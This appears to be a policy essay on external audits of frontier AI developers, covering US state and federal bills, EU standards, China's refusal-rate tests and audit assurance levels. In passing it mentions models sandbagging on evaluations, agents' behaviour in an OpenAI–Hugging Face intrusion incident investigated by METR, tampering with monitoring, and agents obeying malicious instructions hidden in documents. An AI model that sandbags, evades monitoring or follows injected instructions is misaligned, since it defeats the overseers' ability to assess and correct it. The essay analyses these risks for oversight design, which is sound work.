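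Connecticut's rule is narrower and, in most respects, clearer. It covers only private claims for personal injury and property damage. If a family sues a developer because its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, the developer may show the jury an IVO's verification if the scope that the state approved included self-harm. The developer may not use the same verification in a lawsuit about a different danger, or in a case that the attorney general brings over the same death. It also may not use a verification against privacy risks to defend a suit for breach of privacy, which is odd because privacy is one of the pilot's stated subjects.

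A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it acted wilfully or recklessly, misled the IVO about something material, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The last exception is useful because it gives an IVO's demands some legal weight. The exception for recklessness will be harder to apply, because recklessness may be one of the main questions at the trial, and the judge would have to form a view of it before the jury could see the verification.

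In both states, a certificate gives a developer another piece of evidence but no immunity. It does not give the developer good standing with the government, as it would under Hadfield's design, and Connecticut expressly excludes verifications from the state's enforcement cases. Developers may still want a certificate to reassure customers or because an insurer asks for it. Connecticut's evaluators may look at how many companies took part, which would be some evidence of whether those reasons are enough to attract developers.

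### Compulsory audits

A legislature can make audits compulsory without offering developers anything in return. Illinois's legislature did this when it passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he intended to sign it. The bill applies to companies that develop large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

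Each of these developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it every year. It would also have to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law. The auditor would have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report would have to cover any material deviations from the law's requirements and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's own conflicts of interest and the methods used. The lead auditor would have to sign it. Because the attorney general could see the full report, a developer could not hide an embarrassing one, as it apparently can under California's law.

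The audit's weakness is that the developer's central duty is to follow a framework it wrote for itself, so a developer could pass more easily by demanding less of itself. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have worked out over many decades what that phrase means for a company's finances, but nobody has done so for frontier AI, and the first few auditors may set the standards through their own practice.

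The Great American AI Act would go further on both points. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft. A federal centre would license IVOs and set their qualifications, standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would verify compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation were adequate, so it could criticise a developer for a weak framework even if the developer was following it.

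Of the American texts described here, this draft comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, since it has both compulsion and licensed private bodies. The main differences are that the IVOs would have to judge what is adequate without a government-set outcome, and that they would report problems to the centre instead of imposing fines. The draft would also partly answer TechNet's complaint about incompatible state schemes. A frontier developer usually sells the same model nationwide, but approval as an IVO in Connecticut carries no status in California. Connecticut's evaluation must include draft legislation on mutual recognition with other states where that would be useful.

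### Regulation by a public agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now describes the dangers of AI as "clearly here" and has called for stronger regulation than a market of verifiers. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their models to testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic was more cautious in 2024, when it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually but thought it was too early to know what standards the tests should apply.

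The important difference from the state schemes is that the agency Amodei wants could block a release. If a tester discovered, a week before launch, that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the agency could stop the launch. An IVO in Connecticut or California could refuse to verify the model, but the developer could still launch it. In Illinois, the problem might appear in the next annual report, if it amounted to a breach of the statute.

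Amodei would still keep private testers. A "qualified third party" would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The public agency would then act on the results. This has an advantage over letting private regulators make the final decision, because the tester can bring scarce expertise without having to forbid a paying customer to release its most valuable product.

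Such an approval process would not remove the problems that led Hadfield and Clark to propose a regulatory market. Officials would still need to understand the test results well enough to overrule a developer, and somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes and near misses to make that decision, yet the Federal Aviation Administration still supervised Boeing badly. Amodei also runs a company that can afford an expensive approval process, while some competitors may not be able to. The threshold of computing power would exempt the smallest of them.

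Three proposals in Congress would create a public regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Amodei's idea because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is nearly the opposite of a safe harbour. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to answer to both a federal regulator and an auditor required by a state.

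## How technical standards are written and used in audits

The bill that passed in Illinois would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has yet written for frontier AI. Without a standard, an auditor can offer little more than an opinion. A standard lists the requirements an auditor should check, indicates what evidence would satisfy them and sometimes sets a pass mark. Customers and judges can also use it to find out what a certificate means.

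Suppose a developer has to show that its model does not help people make biological weapons. A standard for a management process would require the developer to have a procedure for testing models before release, put someone in charge of it and keep records. The auditor would read the procedure, interview staff and check the records. A standard for a test method would specify the questions, the number of attempts at each one and how to grade the answers, so that two laboratories could compare their scores. A standard for a result would set the worst acceptable score. Canada's flammability rule for soft toys sets both a method and a required result. With only a method, the auditor would have a score but no threshold for passing or failing the model, while a developer that only had to meet a required result could choose easy questions.

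The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. Experts from national standards bodies wrote it, mostly on their employers' time, and the standards bodies earn money by selling the text. The standard covers a management process. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and has its managers review the results. A certificate shows that an auditor found this process in place. But each company decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies may accept very different amounts.

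Process standards can still be valuable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life, which allows aviation authorities to audit it. But aviation authorities also know fairly well what a safe aircraft does. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 could find every record in order at a developer whose model gives accurate advice on growing anthrax.

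### The European route

The European Union gives some standards much more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a company that conforms to a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies draft harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins when the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first one for AI, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or policing. A provider that follows it still has to show separately that, for example, its training data are good enough.

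The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed. Both are private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, assigned quality management to a working group led by Small Business Standards, an association representing small firms. The consumer organisation ANEC also contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

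The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, although adopting it would have saved a lot of work. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still leave job applicants exposed to discrimination.

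Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The committee then missed its April 2025 deadline and an extension to August. In October CEN and CENELEC agreed that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported.

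CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. A week later it was still the only harmonised standard under the Act, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delays had helped to persuade legislators to postpone the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that follows the standard can therefore already be presumed to comply with a duty that does not yet apply to it.

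To use EN 18286, a company compares its procedures with the standard's requirements, fills the gaps and documents the result. An outside auditor can check the same requirements, but most providers of high-risk systems may assess and declare their own conformity before they put the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, on a product. Where the EU AI Act requires an outside check, a certifier approved by a national authority must do it. This requires enough competent certifiers.

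None of this does much for the oversight of frontier models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Act instead refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, obliges the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay". Those standards are meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and existing product laws together, so they will not provide the missing standards for frontier developers.

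### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates JTC 21. It searched online for people who said they belonged to the committee and found 143. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent. Only 13 came from civil society. The Commission responded by citing a survey, begun in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

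Neither figure is conclusive. The campaigners could count only people who advertised their membership, and the Commission does not say whether it counts self-employed consultants with corporate clients as independent. A public list of members and their employers would help, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish one. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Companies also gain influence in ways that a headcount misses. A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page, so a company that brings its existing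 internal policy can shape the standard from the start. The EU does fund some opposition, giving ANEC an average of about €1.37 million a year, but that money has to cover ANEC's work on standards of every kind.

The committee needs the knowledge of engineers from industry, but their presence is more of a problem because some of the questions it must answer are not about engineering. The Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not define the word. If the committee sets a numerical limit, private experts will have made a political decision, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark criticize. If it writes only procedures, each company will decide for itself what is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

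In Hadfield and Clark's design, a private regulator could use an industry standard if it worked, but would risk its licence if the standard was too lax to achieve the outcome the government wanted. Europe has a weaker form of this control: the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after it has been cited. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was neither transparent nor balanced. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of standards meaningful, though it urged more openness.

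The Commission's review checks whether a standard matches the law, but the Commission has no further power over the technical content. If the law never specified how much risk is allowed, reviewers can't say that a standard permits too much. Tying private standards to public outcomes therefore answers the objection well only when the government has stated an outcome precisely enough for reviewers to tell when a standard fails to meet it.

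### China's pass mark

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the Chinese government, set numbers of this kind for chatbots in the 2024 standard whose refusal rates Hadfield and Clark report. A company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering out forbidden content. It also needs two banks of at least 500 test questions each. Its chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions in one bank and may refuse at most 5 per cent of the permitted questions in the other.

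Both limits are needed because a model that refused every question would score perfectly on the forbidden ones and fail on the permitted ones, and a model that answered every question would do the reverse. An inspector can also repeat the test and catch a company that lied about its score, whereas a promise to manage risks appropriately is much harder to disprove.

Passing is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest. A model can answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions, or 5 per cent, and still pass. If those 25 are the only questions about explosives, the model has no working safeguard on explosives. The score also averages over single attempts, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

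Chance also affects the result. A model that would refuse only 93 per cent of all forbidden questions has about a 4 per cent chance of passing on a random sample of 500. If its developer could draw ten fresh samples and report the best one, the chance would rise to more than a third. Developers also compile their own question banks, so they can fill them with blunt requests that any model would refuse. The keyword requirement is even weaker because it measures the length of a list, and a filter that blocks the name of a poison may let through a description of how to make it.

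Much of what the standard treats as forbidden is political, so a high score may partly measure how well a model censors. But a government could adapt the method to other uses, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. It could keep the questions secret, set a separate pass mark for each subject and have skilled attackers rephrase each question many times. It would also need biologists to judge whether the answers were useful, since a model can answer a question and still give worthless advice.

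### Standards for buyers, and the government's test methods

Some standards exist because customers want them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed start-up, wrote AIUC-1 for businesses that buy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or processing refunds. AIUC-1 combines requirements for the seller's internal controls with repeated technical tests of the agent, such as whether it leaks data or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. A buyer can ask the seller for the certificate instead of writing its own questionnaire. The company also offers insurance linked to the certificate.

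Technical testing makes AIUC-1 more informative than a certificate that covers only management processes. The start-up has mixed incentives, because it gains from certifying many customers but loses if certified agents cause expensive claims. The larger limitation for frontier safety is that buyers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank wants to know whether an agent will reveal account details, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a virus.

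A public body is better placed to develop that test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a taxpayer-funded federal agency. It evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity and biology. It can draw on government secrets that a committee of company employees should not see. Private auditors could use its methods instead of inventing their own, but following its guidance is voluntary.

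### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

American courts can give a voluntary standard some force even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a published standard is evidence of which precautions were known and practicable. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, could already serve as such evidence.

The argument that a developer could be careless even when it follows industry practice relies partly on a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The same reasoning could apply to a safety test. If a test costs $200,000 and would cut the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $1 million. A developer that skipped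 the test could look careless even if every competitor had skipped it too.

The case supports only part of the argument. It shows that following common practice does not excuse a company, so meeting a lenient industry standard may not protect a developer, but it does not show that departing from a voluntary standard is negligent. An injured person who relies on a standard would still have to persuade the court that the precaution was reasonable and would have prevented the injury. Causation may be very hard to prove if the injury began with an anonymous user and a model that the developer has since replaced.

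Sellers of standards also advertise them as legal protection. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a sales page from the British standards body BSI, lists lower exposure to liability among the benefits of the British edition of EN 18286. Following the standard and keeping good records may reduce a company's liability, but those records, like an auditor's warning, can also help an injured person's case.

The wording of a standard therefore affects its value in court. If it names a test, an injured person can prove that the developer did not run it, but if it only recommends considering the risks, the developer can use almost any memo to show that it did. Companies that help write standards have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and Hallensleben said that many participants in the European process favour "best practice" over enforceable requirements. Kierans and colleagues want the next version of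 NIST's framework to require developers to record how they trade off risks against other goals, and why. Such records would make the framework much more useful to a court, though a developer worried about lawsuits might not adopt it.

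## What an audit of a frontier developer involves

An auditor needs enough access to see whether a developer meets a standard. Most outside testers of frontier models have only the access that any customer can buy. A few have more, under confidential contracts that each set their own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more thorough audits, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work at organisations that might carry them out, such as METR and Apollo Research.

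### Scope and criteria

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. A developer with a well-behaved public chatbot may also have a research model with fewer safeguards, a special version for a government customer and poorly protected servers. An auditor who examines only the chatbot can be right about it and still give the public a false impression of the company. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it without the public version's filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

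Legislators can also get the scope of an audit wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Center warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

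METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, mostly about what OpenAI's agents had done and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the design of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. That was reasonable for a short inquiry, but a regulator would probably care most about the questions that were left out.

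The auditor also needs criteria. Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to test whether each new model can help someone build biological weapons, and to delay the release of any that scores above 60 per cent. The auditor could check compliance by reading the test records, rerunning some of the questions and confirming that the model scored 52 per cent before its release. To judge whether the policy is good enough, the auditor would have to ask whether the questions resemble what a real attacker needs to know, whether more skilled testers could get more help from the model, and why the limit is 60 per cent rather than 40.

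Compliance checks can catch broken promises and selective reporting without requiring the auditor to decide how much risk is acceptable. But they miss a bad policy that the developer follows faithfully. An auditor could catch this by judging whether the policy itself is adequate, though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards to judge by. Auditors would have to rely heavily on industry practice and their own expertise, so a developer could dismiss an unwelcome verdict as one expert's opinion.

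American states have mostly chosen to check compliance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's SB 53 as an approach in which the government trusts companies to design their own risk management and verifies what they say about it. Illinois's audit would also check compliance, which is a sensible place to start while there is no agreement on what an adequate policy contains.

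### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference, and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
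| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; detailed safety documents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
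| 4: very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks of the hardware; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already reach level 1, might reach level 2 by mid-year, and could not reach the higher levels before 2027. The top level borrows from arms control, and they suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

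The most important difference is between levels 2 and 3, because below level 3 the auditor assumes the developer isn't trying to deceive it. At level 2, for example, an auditor samples a developer's records. If the developer skipped a required safety review for 5 of its last 100 model updates, and the auditor opens 10 of the 100 files at random, the auditor has about a 58 per cent chance of missing all five. Opening 50 files cuts that chance to about 3 per cent. But if the developer removes the five files first, no sample of the remaining files will find them.

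A Level 1 audit provides little assurance about the gravest risks. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, such an auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but a hostile government could spend a year trying to get that help. Large developers could afford to go beyond this level, since even $5 million a year would be less than 1 per cent of revenue for any developer that the state laws count as large. The greater obstacles are that the methods for deeper audits are not ready and that developers would have to reveal their secrets.

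### Models, documents and staff

An auditor needs to test the model with and without its safeguards, because the version without them shows what a thief or a skilled attacker might obtain. Developers worry that outsiders will leak what they see. Auditors can reduce that risk by working at the company's offices, using monitored computers and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's software for protecting both sides has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. They also propose that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

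Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The three reviewers could not run the internal model most involved in the incident, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems.

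OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI eventually supplied a much larger set. To check how complete that set was, METR took 100 random messages sent by the agents and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Auditors without full access to a company's systems can use this kind of check to look for missing evidence. If METR had stopped after the first visit, it would have based its report only on transcripts that OpenAI had selected, less than a quarter of the number it eventually used.

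METR wants future investigators of serious incidents to have broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Auditors also need to interview staff, because a company's documents may describe a procedure that nobody follows. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a method for AI systems in general. The assessor charts who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then asks each person whether they did their part. At a frontier developer, an auditor could ask the manager who approved a release which test results they had read, and ask the testers whether those results were finished by the date of the approval.

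This works only if employees feel able to answer honestly, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that harder to assume. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

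Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes Korbak as METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. The three say they followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Balesni, who also worked on the inquiry, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

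The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss people who mishandled secrets, and a company that could not punish leaks would be foolish to let auditors in. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. An audit contract could help by listing what staff may share, allowing interviews without managers present and forbidding retaliation for honest answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers mainly as a safeguard for the highest levels of assurance, but the dispute is a reason to want them at every level.

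### Testing and its cost

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own tests and applying independent methods. Confirmation costs less and can reveal that a developer exaggerated its results or left out the bad ones, but it is unlikely to uncover a danger the developer never thought to test for. An auditor needs its own questions and skilled attackers to find such dangers.

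Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state in advance what they will measure and what would count as failure, so that nobody can reinterpret a bad result afterwards. The auditor also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. Some models may deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. From level 2, auditors could look for signs of this inside the model. An auditor who sees only the answers may mistake a model that is sandbagging for a harmless one.

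Computing can be a large part of an audit's cost. METR charged OpenAI no fee, but in six days it used about $400,000 in free credits, enough to pay for a level 1 audit at the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. METR needed so much computing because many transcripts were far too long for people to read. It had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time.

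GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. METR depended on OpenAI for the evidence, the computing power and the model that did most of the reading. It could have reduced this dependence by using another company's model, but OpenAI might well have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. A downloadable model running on OpenAI's premises would avoid that objection, though it might do the analysis less well.

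### The developer's reply and publication

In the process Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor shows the developer its draft findings, and the developer can correct factual errors and offer evidence the auditor missed. The auditor keeps a record of these responses, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disagreements. The final report describes what the audit covered and left out, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasons for them, and any recommended fixes. The developer's board and senior executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

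It can be hard to tell whether a change to a draft report corrects it or softens it. OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text including an agreed description of it, and METR said it had not. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private version had contained more than a hundred. After further comments from OpenAI, METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

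METR wrote that it relies on good relationships with companies and knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has continued to criticise OpenAI, and in October 2026 it reported gaps in the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Even so, an evaluator that needs a company's invitation has a reason to be tactful, whether or not it charges a fee.

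Anthropic proposed stronger terms in June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The law would require developers of advanced AI to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The developer would have to give the evaluator an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's information and analysis, and of whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The review would say where the evaluator disagreed, especially about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information but could otherwise publish freely, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

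These terms go well beyond a compliance check, because the evaluator can say that the developer has underestimated a danger. They would also stop a developer from removing criticism just because it was embarrassing. A developer could still obstruct a review by labeling an awkward fact confidential or arguing that a question was not relevant. The quoted terms also give the evaluator no explicit right to inspect logs or interview staff of its choosing, so a review under them might provide little more than level 1 assurance.

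Anthropic would find the requirement easier to meet than some of its competitors would, because METR already reviews its risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on a draft of an internal review and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Readers can't check that evidence, but they can see which conclusions rely on it.

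### After the report

An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days. Suppose an auditor finds that a model poses little risk of cyberattacks, and a week later the developer lets it browse the web and run programs. The auditor's conclusion may no longer hold, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to repeat each part of an audit as often as its subject changes. Auditors might examine a company's decision-making once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for products that change constantly. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change.

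Nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be before it counts as material. Certificates might lapse every week if every adjustment counted, but if only new models did, the developer in the example could keep its certificate after giving the model its new tools. A fixed schedule is simpler. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. But a frontier developer could release several models between two of Illinois's annual audits.

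Developers may also fix problems before the auditor publishes its report. This makes the model safer sooner, but a report that describes only the repaired model would hide how often the developer makes serious mistakes. The report should list the problems the auditor found and the developer fixed, and the next audit should check that the fixes are still in place.

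## Where competent auditors come from, and what places without them can do

Auditing a frontier developer takes people who can attack a model, read its training records and notice when a manager's account doesn't match the files. A regulatory market needs people with these skills both in the auditing firms and in the government office that licenses them.

A shortage of skilled government officials does more damage than a shortage of good auditors. Suppose a careful auditor charges a developer $2 million, a careless one charges $500,000, and both report that the model passed. Skilled officials could rerun some of the tests and find out which auditor had missed something. Without such officials, both auditors will keep their licences, and the developer can save $1.5 million by hiring the careless one. The careful auditor then has to test less thoroughly or lose clients, so training more auditors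 would not help for long. A government with skilled officials but too few good auditors can at least refuse to license the bad ones.

### Staffing the government office

The European Union has had trouble staffing an office of this kind. Its AI Office supervises frontier developers directly instead of licensing auditors, but it needs the same experts. On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit responsible at 36 people. The Commission's own figure is over 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either count, the unit has about a quarter of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain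 recommended as a minimum for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as reported in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Legislators have meanwhile given the office more work. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission itself will carry out pre-sale checks on some AI systems that the office supervises. The preamble urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge, but leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure. The EU also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, as Stan reported. The office can put hard questions to them, but it still needs staff who know enough to choose those questions.

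Governments also compete with each other for these people. The UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and had more freedom from civil service procedures. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, a notable loss for a unit of about forty.

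Good certifiers have reason to want a capable supervisor, because it can catch rivals who skimp. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, asked for such supervision in *KI-MIG*, which calls on the state to build up effective market surveillance authorities quickly.

### Accreditors, certifiers and individual auditors

In established industries, a buyer who can't judge an auditor relies on a chain of organisations, each of which checks the competence of the next. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses certification bodies, which choose, train and supervise the auditors who visit companies.

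ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, extends this chain to AI. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It supplements the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO (2025) intends it for both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new. An accreditation body could object, for example, if a certifier sent an auditor who knew only factory quality control to inspect an AI company.

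The accreditation body needs its own AI experts to notice such a problem, but it is new to AI too. UKAS, for example, was still developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers after the UK government published its plans for the field in September 2025.

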